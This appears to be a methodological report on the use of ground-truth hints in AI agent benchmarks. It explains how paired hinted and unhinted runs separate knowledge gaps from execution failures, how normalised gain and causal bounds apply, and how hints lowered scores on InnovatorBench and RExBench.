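# Ground-truth hints in agent benchmarks: telling knowledge gaps from procedure gaps

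## What is a ground-truth hint, and why give one to an agent under test?

A ground-truth hint is correct information that evaluators take from a test's answer key and give to an AI agent while it works on the task. They run the same tasks with and without the hint and compare the scores. If an agent fails alone but succeeds with the hint, evaluators usually infer that it was missing something the hint contained. If it fails both times, they usually infer that something else is wrong with the agent or the task.

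An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools, running code or acting in an environment. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, files, prompts, memory and limits. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the results. Each task normally has a reference solution, which is the answer, method or code that the benchmark's makers consider correct.

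Anthropic describes a typical test in its engineering guide to agent evaluations. A coding agent receives tools, a task and an environment, then alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code behaves as it should, grade the work it leaves in the environment. Mistakes can compound over many turns, so it is hard to tell from a failed run where the trouble began. The test makers' idea of a correct answer can also be too narrow. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking task because it had found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better.

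### A cost report with a missing rate

Suppose an agent has to work out the full cost of a building project. It has a folder containing a timesheet export, the subcontractors' bills and a list of materials. Its instructions are to count each shift once and to apply overhead according to the company's in-house rule. That rule adds 37% to the cost of the firm's own labour and nothing to subcontractors or materials, but it is in a finance memo that is not in the folder. Own labour comes to £40,000, subcontractors to £10,000 and materials to £8,000. Overhead is therefore £14,800, and the reference answer is £72,800.

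One agent reads every file correctly but finds no rate, so it assumes a plausible 20% and reports £66,000. Its arithmetic is correct, but it has a knowledge gap, meaning that it lacks information the task needs, whether a fact, a document, a rule or a method. Another agent has the memo and applies the 37% rate correctly, but it reports £75,540 because the export lists £2,000 worth of shifts twice and the agent never removes the duplicates. This agent has a procedure gap, meaning that it has the information it needs but does not carry out the work correctly.

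A grader that checks only the total gives both agents zero. With the memo, the first agent gets to £72,800 and the second agent's answer doesn't change. A failure that remains when the agent has the hint is a residual failure. One agent can have both faults, in which case the memo fixes one of them but the score stays at zero.

The example follows a design by Tian, Li and colleagues (2026). *Ignorance or Incompetence?* uses fifteen new or adapted tasks that depend on private conventions, such as a baseline denominator of 235 where 240 would be just as defensible. The instruction is byte-for-byte the same with and without the hint. It mentions only "the established in-house specification" and tells the agent to use common conventions if it finds none, so that an agent without the document still submits an answer. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the Claude Code harness, passed 68% of its 75 runs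 with the document and none without it.

The zero follows almost entirely from the design, since a private convention picks one of several reasonable answers and an agent can't work out which one through skill. The 68% is more interesting because it means that nearly a third of the runs failed even with the conventions available. The document held terms, formulas, reference tables and some utility functions, but never a complete script, so the agent still had to parse files, group records, remove duplicates and write the output in the right form. The figure also depends on more than the model. Tian, Li and colleagues test a configuration of model, harness, tools, budgets and prompting policy, and a hinted comparison has to hold all of these constant.

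Researchers use the word "procedure" for two different things. In *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, as in much work on agent "skills", procedural knowledge means a document that explains how to do a job. By that definition, an agent that has never seen the firm's overhead method has a procedural gap. But that agent may only need to be told the method, whereas an agent that knows the method and still counts shifts twice needs something else. In this report, not knowing a method is therefore a knowledge gap, and "procedure gap" refers only to failures to carry out work for which the agent has the information.

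### What evaluators can hand over

A reference solution contains several kinds of information, and evaluators can give the agent any of them separately. The options for the cost-report task are below.

| Hint | Work it removes | Work it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer (£72,800) | The whole calculation | Copying the figure, and producing any working the grader also checks |
| Relevant document (the finance memo) | Finding where the firm states its rule | Reading the memo, picking out the rule, applying it to the data |
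| Governing rule (37% on own labour only) | Finding and interpreting the memo | Cleaning the timesheets, sorting the costs, calculating |
| Plan (remove repeats, total each category, add overhead, write the report) | Choosing the steps and their order | Every step, and finding the rate if the plan omits it |
| Pseudocode (the plan in near-code, with the formula) | Most of the design of the program | Writing code that runs, matching the file formats, debugging |
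| Finished code | Writing the program | Running it on the right files, fixing what breaks, checking the output |

How much each hint in the table helps depends on why the agent is failing, so the hints can't be neatly ranked from less help to more. An agent given the plan may still lack the rate, and the rule doesn't help an agent that skips the cleaning. The final answer is often the least useful hint for diagnosis, because an agent that copies £72,800 into a report hasn't shown that it can find the rate or use it. The figure may not even help the agent if the grader runs its program on a different project's files.

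### Reasons for giving the answer away

The most common reason to give an agent ground-truth hints is to find which step of a task limits its performance. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, tests four models with hints added in stages. The models first receive only the pages that contain the evidence, so they don't have to find them. Next they also receive descriptions of where the evidence lies on those pages, and finally the individual facts from each region. Extracting the facts turned out to be the largest obstacle. A single comparison between all the hints and none could not have separated that difficulty from the difficulty of finding the pages.

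Evaluators also use hints to estimate how much a better component could help before they build it. In *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026), a system searches company filings for passages that answer a question. One condition limits the search to the correct filing, and another limits it to the correct pages within that filing. The improvement from the first condition is an estimate of how much the system could gain by finding the right document more often. Errors that remain when the system is given the correct pages come from how it picks or uses passages. The paper calls these conditions "empirical upper bounds", a common but risky term. *Thought-Retriever* (2026) called its gold passages a "theoretical upper bound", but its own method, which gives the model condensed notes, won more than half of its comparisons against them on one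 group of tasks.

Evaluators can also use hinted runs to check the benchmark. If no agent completes the cost report even with the memo, the work may be hard, the answer key may be wrong, or a file may be missing. Tian, Li and colleagues used this check to select tasks. They kept a task only if their stronger configuration passed at least three of five runs with the document and none without it, and a second configuration, Qwen3.6-Plus in a different harness, passed at most two of five with it. Seven of the fifteen tasks met these criteria. The retained tasks show a large difference between conditions partly because they were selected for it, so evaluators who screen this way should be careful about what they report. Tian, Li and colleagues accept this and treat any statistic on the retained set as purely descriptive.

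In research tasks, where coming up with the idea is part of the job, a hint also changes the task from discovering a method to replicating a published one. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes its hinted mode, in which the agent sees guidance to the solution right after the task description, as a test of replicating specific ideas.

### Precursors in psychology and question answering

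In the 1960s, developmental psychologists asked a similar question about children, which was whether young children remember poorly because they lack a strategy or because the strategy doesn't work for them. *Multilab Direct Replication of Flavell, Beach, and Chinsky (1966)* (Elliott, Morey and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known experiment. John Flavell and two co-workers tested 60 children from kindergarten, second grade and fifth grade. An experimenter pointed to a series of pictures, and the child had to point to them in the same order, in some trials after 15 seconds behind the lowered visor of a toy space helmet. A lip-reader watched for signs that the child was naming the pictures. The five-year-olds almost never named them, and the older children did so more often.

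Flavell took this as evidence of a "production deficiency", which Brown and DeLoache (1977) define in *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation*: the child does not produce a suitable memory strategy spontaneously, but can use one after training, and then remembers more. In a "mediational deficiency", the child produces the strategy, with or without instruction, but it doesn't help. To tell the two apart, an experimenter supplies the strategy and sees whether memory improves. A hinted run applies the same logic to an agent. Brown and DeLoache add that researchers had rarely documented mediational deficiencies, probably because they had studied so few strategies. They also complain that the standard experiment did not show what the children who did not rehearse were doing instead. Similarly, an agent benchmark that records only passes and failures does not show what an agent did when it failed.

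Later work complicated both parts of this account. When 17 laboratories repeated the 1966 experiment, Elliott and colleagues found the general pattern largely intact, but a substantial share of five- and six-year-olds named the pictures at least sometimes. In *The Contribution of Mediator-Based Deficiencies to Age Differences in Associative Learning*, Dunlosky, Hertzog and Powell-Moman (2005) told younger and older adults which strategy to use, then tested whether they also had trouble retrieving the memory aid later or decoding it. Help can fail at more than one point after a person has accepted it.

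The analogy with agents is useful but inexact. Children with a production deficiency could already name the pictures but lacked the habit of doing so unprompted. A hint may work on an agent in the same way, by reminding it of a formula it had already learned in training, and in that case a higher score does not show that the information was missing. The private 37% rate avoids this problem because no model could have learned it. The problem remains for some tasks in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, whose documents supply difficult algorithms that a capable model could work out for itself, so the hint saves effort as well as providing information.

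The more direct ancestor comes from question answering. Systems that answer questions from a large collection of text usually have a retriever, which finds passages, and a reader, which extracts the answer from them. DrQA, an early example, gave exactly the right answer to 69.5% of questions in the SQuAD dataset in the standard setup, which provides the passage with the question. According to *Open-Domain Question Answering with Pre-Constructed Question Spaces* (2020), its accuracy fell to 27.1% when it had to find the text itself. *End-to-End Open-Domain Question Answering with BERTserini* (2019) measures the reader's share of the failures without giving any hint: it counts the questions whose answer appears somewhere in the retrieved text, then subtracts those where the reader picked out the correct answer in at least one retrieved passage.

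*Knowledge-Aided Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) replaced the last document on the reader's list with the "golden" document, the one with the correct answer, whenever the golden document was missing. Accuracy rose substantially, though the reader still made errors.

The method is still in use, and one of its weaknesses persists. In an experiment in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), three models answered 50 questions either when given every relevant article plus 20 irrelevant ones, or by searching a collection of 609 articles. The models answered better when given the relevant articles than when they searched, as long as the search returned 100 items or fewer. But the two conditions also differ in the number of irrelevant articles, and the paper warns that the article pools are not matched.

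### SciCode's background notes

*SciCode* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied optional hints to scientific programming. The benchmark has 80 research problems, from fields such as quantum chemistry and ecology, divided into 338 subproblems. Scientists wrote background notes that evaluators can include or leave out. A model working without the notes needs scientific knowledge and reasoning as well as coding skill, and including them shifts the emphasis to coding and following instructions. SciCode tested models that wrote code in reply to prompts, rather than agents with tools, but the paired design is the same.

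Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the 2024 study, solved three of the 65 test problems (4.6%) without the notes and eight (12.3%) with them. Its score on subproblems rose from 26.0% to 35.4%, and all ten models improved on this measure. The open models generally gained less than the proprietary ones, which Tian, Gao and colleagues suggest might reflect weaker instruction following. If so, the size of a gain depends partly on how well a model can use a hint, so a small gain is poor evidence that the model already knew the science.

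The notes contain reasoning steps as well as facts, so we cannot tell from the gain which of the two the models lacked. The prompts also differed slightly, because models without the notes were told to recall useful knowledge. SciCode has a second kind of hint, which replaces the model's solutions to earlier subproblems with correct ones so that early errors do not carry forward. Scores generally rose as models saw more of these solutions, then began to fall after nine, possibly because the prompts had become so long.

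Even with the background notes, the best model failed on 57 of the 65 problems. Defects in SciCode may have caused some of what looked like coding failure in 2024. *SciCode-Verified* (2026) reports that these defects had made models look weaker at scientific coding than they were.

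## What does the difference between hinted and unhinted scores measure?

SciCode's background notes raised the best model's score from three of 65 problems to eight. Let p0 be the success rate without a hint (the unhinted rate) and p1 the success rate with it (the hinted rate). The hinted gain is p1 − p0, which comes to 7.7 percentage points here. The normalised gain divides that figure by the share of tasks the agent failed without the hint:

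normalised gain = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

For SciCode this is five problems out of 62, or 8%.

Evaluators use the normalised gain to compare agents that start from different scores. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without "skills", folders of expert instructions for a class of problems. Skills are similar to ground-truth hints, but the benchmark's rules forbid them from containing a task's answer. With skills, GPT-5.5's pass rate rose from 51.5% to 67.3%, and MiniMax M2.7's rose from 18.1% to 34.9% in the same harness. These gains are almost equal, at 15.8 and 16.8 points, but the normalised gains are 32.6% and 20.5%, because GPT-5.5 had fewer failures left to fix. The normalised gain averages 25.5% over all 18 combinations. Applying the formula to the average pass rates, 33.9% and 50.5%, gives 25.1%, so the reported figure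 depends slightly on the calculation used.

Interpreting the normalised gain as the share of failures caused by knowledge gaps requires assumptions that often don't hold for agents.

### Rescued and spoiled tasks

When evaluators run every task with and without the hint, the agent may solve a task both times, only with the hint (a "rescued" task), only without it (a "spoiled" task), or neither time (a residual failure). The hinted gain is the share of rescued tasks minus the share of spoiled ones, so very different results can produce the same gain.

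*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) tested several ways of assisting coding agents. One agent fixed 21 of 30 Python bugs without assistance. With on-screen visual cues, it fixed those 21 and one more. With verbal reminders, it also fixed 22, but these included two new bugs and left out one it had fixed without assistance.

The net gain can be much smaller than the number of changed outcomes. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, studied an agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulator. They replaced one of its observations with an outdated one, then split the run into two copies and let one look at the room again. Across 106 tasks, looking again turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures, a net gain of 6.6 points from 27 changed outcomes. When the agent's observation was already correct, looking again turned two failures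 into successes and six successes into failures. A fresh observation is not part of an answer key, but the difference between hinted and unhinted scores is also the gains minus the losses.

Suppose a paper reports only that an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks without the hint and 60 with it. If the agent still solves all of the original 30 when given the hint, then the hint fixed 30 of the 70 failures, so 43% of them were knowledge gaps. But if the hint also made the agent fail 10 tasks it had solved without it, the hint must have fixed 40 failures to reach the same total, and the share is 57%.

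The totals limit how many tasks the hint could have spoiled or rescued. If it spoiled s tasks, then the agent solved 30 − s tasks in both conditions, the hint rescued 30 + s, and 40 − s remained unsolved in both. None of these numbers can be negative, so s lies between 0 and 30, and the number of rescued tasks lies between 30 and 60.

| Spoiled | Rescued | Solved in both | Solved in neither | Share of the 70 failures rescued |
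|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 43% |
| 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 57% |
| 30 | 60 | 0 | 10 | 86% |

The last row is extreme, since the agent would have to fail every task it had solved without the hint, but the totals alone can't exclude it. They also don't determine the number of residual failures, which are tasks the agent fails both with and without the hint. In every row the agent fails 40 tasks with the hint, but between 10 and 40 of those are residual failures, and the rest are tasks it had solved without the hint.

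Tian and Pearl (2013) show in *Probabilities of Causation*, which first appeared in 2000, that in general the rescued share is at least p1 − p0 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p1 and 1 − p0. These bounds are sharp, so tightening them requires more data or stronger assumptions. The most important assumption here is monotonicity, which means that the hint never causes the agent to fail a task it would otherwise have passed. If monotonicity holds, the normalised gain equals their "probability of sufficiency", the chance that a task the agent failed without the hint would have succeeded with it. If it doesn't hold, the normalised gain is only the lowest value that this chance could have. Epidemiologists use the same formula under the name "relative difference", and Tian and Pearl complain that researchers who attribute cases of disease to a cause rarely state the assumptions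 they need.

The bounds also apply when the hinted score is lower. If the agent had solved 20 tasks with the hint instead of 60, all 20 could still be tasks it failed without the hint. In that case, it would have failed with the hint on all 30 tasks it had solved without it. The agent may therefore have real knowledge gaps even when the gain is negative.

Evaluators who keep the result of every task can count the four groups. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) promise to release task-by-task results for *SkillBuffBench*, their design for testing skills on scientific tasks, so that readers can see where skills do harm. But an agent may act differently each time it attempts the same task, so the counts alone are not conclusive.

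### Repeated runs and chance

If an agent solves a task half the time and a hint makes no difference, one run with the hint and one without are equally likely to put the task in any of the four groups. Over 100 such tasks, evaluators should expect about 25 rescued and 25 spoiled by chance.

Real agents can vary this much on a large share of tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 software tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. The score of an unchanged agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times, so the outcome depended on the attempt for more than a third of the tasks. The variation remained even when the model's temperature was set to zero, which in theory makes its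 choice of words deterministic.

*Agent​s Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variance in scores, while repeating the same configuration produced the other 53.9%. Some agents are more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a computer, one agent received identical scores in all five runs on 48 of 50 tasks. For that agent, one hinted and one unhinted run would be enough to sort nearly every task correctly. Evaluators can't assume their own agent is this consistent until they have repeated some runs.

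Chance is especially misleading when evaluators save money by giving the hint only on tasks the agent has already failed. Any lucky success is then credited to the hint, and tasks that the hint would have spoiled never appear, because the tasks the agent solved are not run again. To account for luck, evaluators can rerun the same failures without the hint and compare the results. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Restarting the system, with or without feedback on the failed answer, repaired at most 6.9% of the failures within three attempts. That rate is low, but if a hint "fixed" 10% of those failures, much of its apparent benefit would be due to chance. A plain restart reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time, so most of the other restarts presumably failed in some new way. An evaluator who diagnoses a knowledge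 gap from one failed transcript may therefore be describing a failure that would not recur in the next run.

Repeated runs of each task also narrow the bounds. Suppose that the same 100 tasks, with the same totals of 30 and 60, turn out to be of three kinds:

| Tasks | Success rate unhinted | Success rate hinted | Rescued (bounds) | Spoiled (bounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 90% | 36 | 0 |
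| 20 | 90% | 60% | 0 to 2 | 6 to 8 |
| 40 | 30% | 30% | 0 to 12 | 0 to 12 |
| All 100 | 30% | 60% | 36 to 50 | 6 to 20 |

Each row's figures come from applying Tian and Pearl's formula to that row and multiplying by the number of tasks. The range for rescues narrows from 30–60 to 36–50, which rules out the naive figure of 30. Kuroki (2012) showed in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* that dividing cases by what is known about them can narrow the bounds in this way. With repeated runs, evaluators can even treat each task as its own group. Shu and Li's *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) gives equivalent bounds for outcomes with more than two values, such as partial credit.

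Repeated runs narrow the range to a single value if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task in each condition. They can't do this for the 40 tasks in the third row, which the agent solves 30% of the time with or without the hint. The hint may do nothing on these tasks, or it may help some attempts and derail as many others. No number of separate runs can distinguish these cases, because nobody sees how a given attempt would have gone in the other condition. Xiao and colleagues came closer by splitting each run from an identical state and having the model always choose its most likely next word. The change in each task's success rate, which doesn't measure the hint's effect on individual attempts, is enough for most diagnostic purposes.

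Running each task more times does not make up for having few tasks. To estimate the uncertainty in a gain, Dong and colleagues plan to resample the benchmark's tasks with replacement 10,000 times and recalculate the gain each time. They use the same draw for both conditions, so each task stays paired with itself. This method is sound, but their benchmark so far has four tasks with three runs per condition, so the resulting interval can reflect only the variety among those four tasks.

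### When information and execution both fail

So far each failure has had one cause. Suppose instead that success requires both the right information, which the agent has with probability 0.5, and correct execution, which it manages with probability 0.6. If the two are independent, the unhinted success rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A perfect hint raises it to 0.6, perfect execution without the hint raises it to 0.5, and both together raise it to 1.0. The separate gains of 0.3 and 0.2 add up to 0.5, but the combined gain is 0.7.

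The missing 0.2 is the share of tasks on which the agent has both problems. Out of 100 tasks, the agent solves 30, lacks only information on 30, fails only in execution on 20, and has both problems on the other 20. Neither a hint nor better execution is enough on its own to solve those last 20.

The normalised gain is again 30 out of 70, or 43%, and this time the hint caused no new failures. Yet the agent lacked information on 50 of its 70 failures, or 71%. The gain includes only the failures that information alone could fix, and leaves out those where the agent also made an execution error, so it depends on how well the agent executes. The same hint raises this agent's score by 30 points and would raise the score of an agent that executes perfectly by 50, though both lack information equally often.

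A two-by-two experiment can reveal the overlap. It needs a second kind of help that improves execution without supplying the missing information. For the cost report in the previous section, this could be a tested program that removes duplicate shifts and does the arithmetic once the agent has entered an overhead rule. Evaluators then run all four combinations:

| | Agent does all the work | Program does the calculation |
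|---|---|---|
| No memo | 30% | 50% |
| Memo | 60% | 100% |

The memo adds 30 points in the first column and 50 in the second. The difference of 20 points is the interaction, which would be zero if the effects of the memo and the program added up. If we compare ratios instead, there is no interaction, because the memo doubles the score in both columns. In practice, the program will not make execution perfect, and it must not contain the 37% rate, or it would also act as a hint.

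Few hinted tests include all four combinations. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of investigations into natural disasters, gave an agent one kind of help at a time. A list of the relevant files raised its score by 14.7 points, while a short plan changed it by −0.5, well within the margin of error. The plan's small effect doesn't rule out trouble with planning, because the agent still had to find the files, and a plan might help more once it had them. Dong and colleagues did test combinations, running each skill condition with the agent's memory of earlier work switched on and off. Memory can hold the same information as a skill, so the two together could add less than the sum of their separate gains.

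Some indirect evidence suggests that information and execution multiply. If they do, then among agents that lack information equally often, those with better execution should have both higher unhinted scores and larger gains. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) found this pattern under strict scoring. Gains from skills ranged from 5.8 to 19.2 points and correlated strongly with the models' scores without skills (0.95 and 0.97). Random error in the unhinted scores would lower the correlation, so it is unlikely to explain the result. But under looser scoring, all models gained between 5.1 and 7.4 points and the correlation was only 0.45. SkillsBench also has a counterexample, in which Gemini 3.5 Flash started at 41.1% and gained 7.1 points, while GLM 5.1 started at 32.7% and gained 25.7.

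### When is a hinted score an upper bound?

Dong and colleagues describe performance with a hand-picked skill as an upper bound on what agents could achieve if they had to find the skill themselves. Cui and colleagues call each of their forms of help a "diagnostic upper bound". The idea is that a search tool can at best deliver exactly the right information, so better searching could not raise the score above the hinted one. This is true only if several conditions hold.

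The hint has to be correct and complete enough to stand in for the information in question. If a memo misprints a rate, the agent's score with that memo doesn't put a limit on how much the correct rate would raise the score.

The agent must also be able to ignore the hint and work exactly as it would have without it. Ideal use of the hint could then never lower its score. A language model can't quite do this, because it processes the hint along with everything else in its input, where the hint takes up space and may influence later steps. Some agents do score lower with correct hints. The measured p1 is what the agent achieved with the information, which may be less than it could have achieved.

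Hinted and unhinted runs need the same budget and grading. If the hinted runs also allow more steps, some of the gain comes from the extra steps. If a long hint uses part of a fixed token budget, the agent has less left for the work. Dong and colleagues fix rounds, time and tokens across conditions, and Cui and colleagues keep the model, budget, tools and scoring unchanged. Even with these fixed, a control hint is needed to show that the hint's content made the difference, not just the extra text.

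When the conditions hold, the bound limits only the score that one agent can reach by receiving one piece of information. If an agent completes 60% of cost reports with the finance memo in its folder, a search tool that finds only the memo shouldn't take that agent beyond 60%. The score might still rise above 60% with a clearer memo, a stronger model, a different harness, more time, or a search tool that also finds last year's report with the calculation laid out.

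The reference solution also doesn't limit what agents can do. On a pass-or-fail task it gets full marks by construction, so no agent can score higher. But where the score measures quality, speed or profit, an agent may have a better method than the benchmark's makers, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it found a loophole in the flight-booking policy. A hint that steers such an agent towards the reference method could make its work worse.

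Agents can also outscore the model that helps them. *Learning by Doing* (2026) describes a system that compiles skills from a "teacher" model's successful work for other models to use. On one benchmark of business tasks, the teacher, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 52.8%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed between 56.8% and 58.3% with the skills. This is partly because the teacher had only one attempt at each task, so its score is a noisy measure of what it could do. But the smaller model also improved on tasks that the teacher had failed, so a skill that one model works out on one task can evidently help with others that the same model gets wrong.

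### Failures that no hint could fix

Failures that remain after a hint may come from an incomplete hint or a faulty task rather than a procedure gap. *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a useful account of this problem for tests in which a model predicts people's decisions. The benchmark uses public records from a prediction market, where traders bet on events such as interest-rate cuts. A model sees part of a trader's history and predicts either which side the trader will end up on or the direction (buy or sell) and size of the next trade.

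Yang and colleagues separate two kinds of failure using "oracle" tests, which give models stronger, better-organised signals than the normal inputs do. In an interface failure, the model could have used the evidence, but the normal input didn't present it in a suitable form. In an observability failure, even strong signals can't determine the answer because it depends on something missing from the records, such as a trader's limited funds or a strategy pursued elsewhere. A large improvement with the oracle points to an interface failure. If the improvement is small, Yang and colleagues suspect missing information, ambiguous labels or inherently hard cases.

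Better retrieval or memory can fix an interface failure, whereas an observability failure calls for new data or a different question. But a small improvement is weaker evidence than a large one, because it would also appear if the model received enough information and used it badly, which would be a procedure gap. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 made many of the same errors whether it saw a trader's recent history, a summary profile or examples from similar traders. Some cases were therefore difficult with all three kinds of context, but the result doesn't establish whether the difficulty lies in the cases or in the model.

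Agent benchmarks have equivalents of all these problems. In the cost report, "count each shift once" is ambiguous if a worker clocked out for lunch and the export lists two entries. A faulty grader might reject £72,800 because it expects a number without a currency sign. If the subcontractors' folder is missing a bill that the answer key includes, the task is unsolvable with or without the memo. Benchmarks routinely check for some of these problems. SkillsBench accepts a task only if its reference solution runs and passes the grader, which catches many broken tasks but not a grader that rejects other correct answers. Dong and colleagues rerun or flag attempts that end in a network fault or a crash, and do not count them against the model.

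Defective tasks also distort the normalised gain, which is calculated as if a perfect agent would score 100%. Suppose that 10 of the 100 tasks in the worked example are unsolvable. Only 60 of the agent's 70 failures were then fixable, so the same gain of 30 tasks gives a normalised gain of 50% instead of 43%. An evaluator who overlooks the defects will underestimate the value of the information and attribute the 10 unavoidable failures to poor execution.

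## Do agents succeed when they are handed the solution?

Agents usually do better when evaluators give them the solution, but many still fail, and some do worse than they did without it. One of the largest drops was on InnovatorBench, where only one agent received ground-truth solutions to the research tasks. Its average score fell by more than 40%.

### InnovatorBench's lower scores

Wu and colleagues drew the benchmark's 20 tasks from 14 papers on language-model research. For each task, the agent gets a working code repository without the paper's main innovation. It has to produce something that performs as well as that innovation, such as a cleaner training set or a better reward function. Most tasks allow at least 24 hours and eight large GPUs. The starting baseline scores about 0 and the reference solution about 80, so an agent with a better method than the paper's can score above 80.

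Wu and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher who followed the hint could earn about 80% of the score. Agents normally can't see the hint. The hinted runs used only Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, which opened the hint right after reading the task description.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Score without hint | Score with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data construction | 4 | 25.47 | 15.21 |
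| Data filtering | 3 | 30.89 | 16.87 |
| Data augmentation | 5 | 22.73 | 1.00 |
| Loss design | 3 | 12.98 | 22.65 |
| Reward design | 2 | 11.56 | 15.06 |
| Scaffold construction | 3 | 36.63 | 21.04 |
| Weighted average | 20 | 24.01 | 13.88 |

Loss design changes the quantity a model minimises during training, and reward design changes how its outputs earn reward. Wu and colleagues argue that these tasks require exploration, which the hint lets the agent skip. They think that the agent couldn't code well enough to reproduce the solution on the data tasks, and that small errors in its training and inference scripts ruined the result.

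Weak coding can't be the whole explanation, because the same agent also wrote the code for the unhinted runs. When asked to choose 800 maths problems from 10,000 as training data for a reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 81.37 without the hint and 29.49 with it. When asked to write training examples about people's changing mental states, it scored 86.34 without the hint and 5.00 with it. Both unhinted scores are above 80, so the agent had matched the reference solution without seeing it and had no knowledge gap for the hint to fill.

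But the hint could still change the agent's plan. Without it, the agent can choose any method that raises the score, including a simple one that it knows how to implement. An agent given the hint tries to reproduce the paper's method, which may be harder to code. Wu and colleagues come close to this explanation when they note that the hinted agent did worse than the "symbolic method" it had implemented alone. If this explanation is right, the agent did fail at coding, but on a harder task that it took on because of the hint. The two scores would then measure performance on different tasks, and the difference between them wouldn't measure the value of the information. Evaluators can't confirm this from scores alone and would have to compare the programs that the agent wrote with and without the hint.

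The size of the drop is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues report no error bars, and each domain has only two to five tasks. The score fell on nine tasks, rose on six and stayed at zero on five. The two tasks described above account for about two thirds of the net fall. Without those two tasks, the average score is 17.4 without hints and 13.5 with them. Across all 20 tasks, the mean change is −10.1 points with a standard error of 5.3, so the usual 95% interval just includes zero. The evidence for the gains is even weaker. Most of the rise in loss design comes from one task, which went from 4.50 to 29.37, and one of the two reward-design tasks scored zero both with and without hints.

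Scores on these tasks can also be close to all-or-nothing. On a task about understanding journal covers, GLM-4.5 scored 85.15 and the other three models scored zero. Claude Sonnet 4 might well have scored lower on its two best unhinted tasks if it had repeated them, still without hints.

The agent also stopped early in several hinted runs. On four of the nine tasks where its score fell, it finished within 45 minutes, compared with between 1.5 and 5.5 hours without the hint. It may have implemented the method once and not tried to improve it. With the hint, it was also more likely to end on a submission worse than its best. If we count each run's best submission instead of its last, the average falls from 24.54 without the hint to 16.67 with it, and the drop is about a fifth smaller. A figure caption in the paper mentions a score penalty for viewing the hint, but the paper doesn't say whether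 it applied in this experiment.

### When a hint leads to a harder method

*RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer case of a hint changing the task, because its agents attempted each task five times. It gave them 12 published AI studies, with their code and instructions for extending each one. An agent succeeds if its program's numbers match those from an expert's implementation within a narrow range. The agents couldn't run Python as they worked, so they wrote their programs without testing them.

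Experts wrote two levels of hints. The first helps the agent find files and information, for example by naming the file to edit or pointing to the README's explanation of the settings. The second adds a step-by-step breakdown of the expert's solution. Edwards and colleagues wanted to check that the tasks were possible and learn what made them difficult. They expected the second level to help much more than the first.

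One of the tasks extends a study of a model trained on the board game Othello. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running in the OpenHands harness, succeeded in all five attempts without a hint and all five with the first level of hint. With the step-by-step hint, it failed all five. The steps included a particular helper function, which the agent couldn't use correctly. With less detailed instructions, it wrote the same logic itself, correctly. The strongest agent in the study followed the step-by-step hint and succeeded every time, so the hint was not wrong.

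The agent could already do the task in another way, but it couldn't carry out the expert's solution even when given all of it. An evaluator who looked only at the failed runs would diagnose a procedure gap, but that diagnosis is true only of the expert's solution.

The same level of hint can help an agent on one task and hurt it on another. Claude 4 Sonnet in a simpler harness, aider, succeeded in 13% of its attempts without hints, 20% with the first level and 17% when the second level, step-by-step hints, was added. The second level made little difference on average but a large one on some tasks. With it, the agent went from no successes to four out of five on a task about measuring the complexity of programs, and from three out of five to none on a task that involved testing a vision model.

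A hint can also make an agent do extra work. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) describes a benchmark in which each hint applies to a whole dataset, whether or not a given question needs it. In one dataset, a column that links two tables is corrupted and has to be repaired by reasoning about individual rows. Agents with the hint tried to repair it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 53.5 tool calls per attempt. Removing all the hints raised one agent's accuracy by two points and lowered another's by four. The paper explains that agents can be "misled" by a hint that the question doesn't require.

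### Reproducing a known speedup

The benchmarks discussed so far score agents either on whether they match the expected result or on a scale specific to the task. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure for every task, which allows a direct comparison of several hint formats. Its tasks come from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time. Between June 2024 and May 2025, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to under three.

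Each of the 19 tasks starts from one record's training script, and the agent has to reproduce the improvement that led to the next record. The score is the fraction of the speedup that it recovers:

fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the old record is ten minutes and the new one is eight, an agent whose script takes nine minutes recovers 50% of the improvement. A script that only matches the old record scores zero, and a slower one scores below zero.

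The hints describe the improvement as pseudocode, a short text or a miniature research paper. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the first drafts, and people checked and corrected them. Zhao and colleagues tested four models with five search methods, running each combination three times. Without a hint, no combination recovered more than 20% of the improvement on average.

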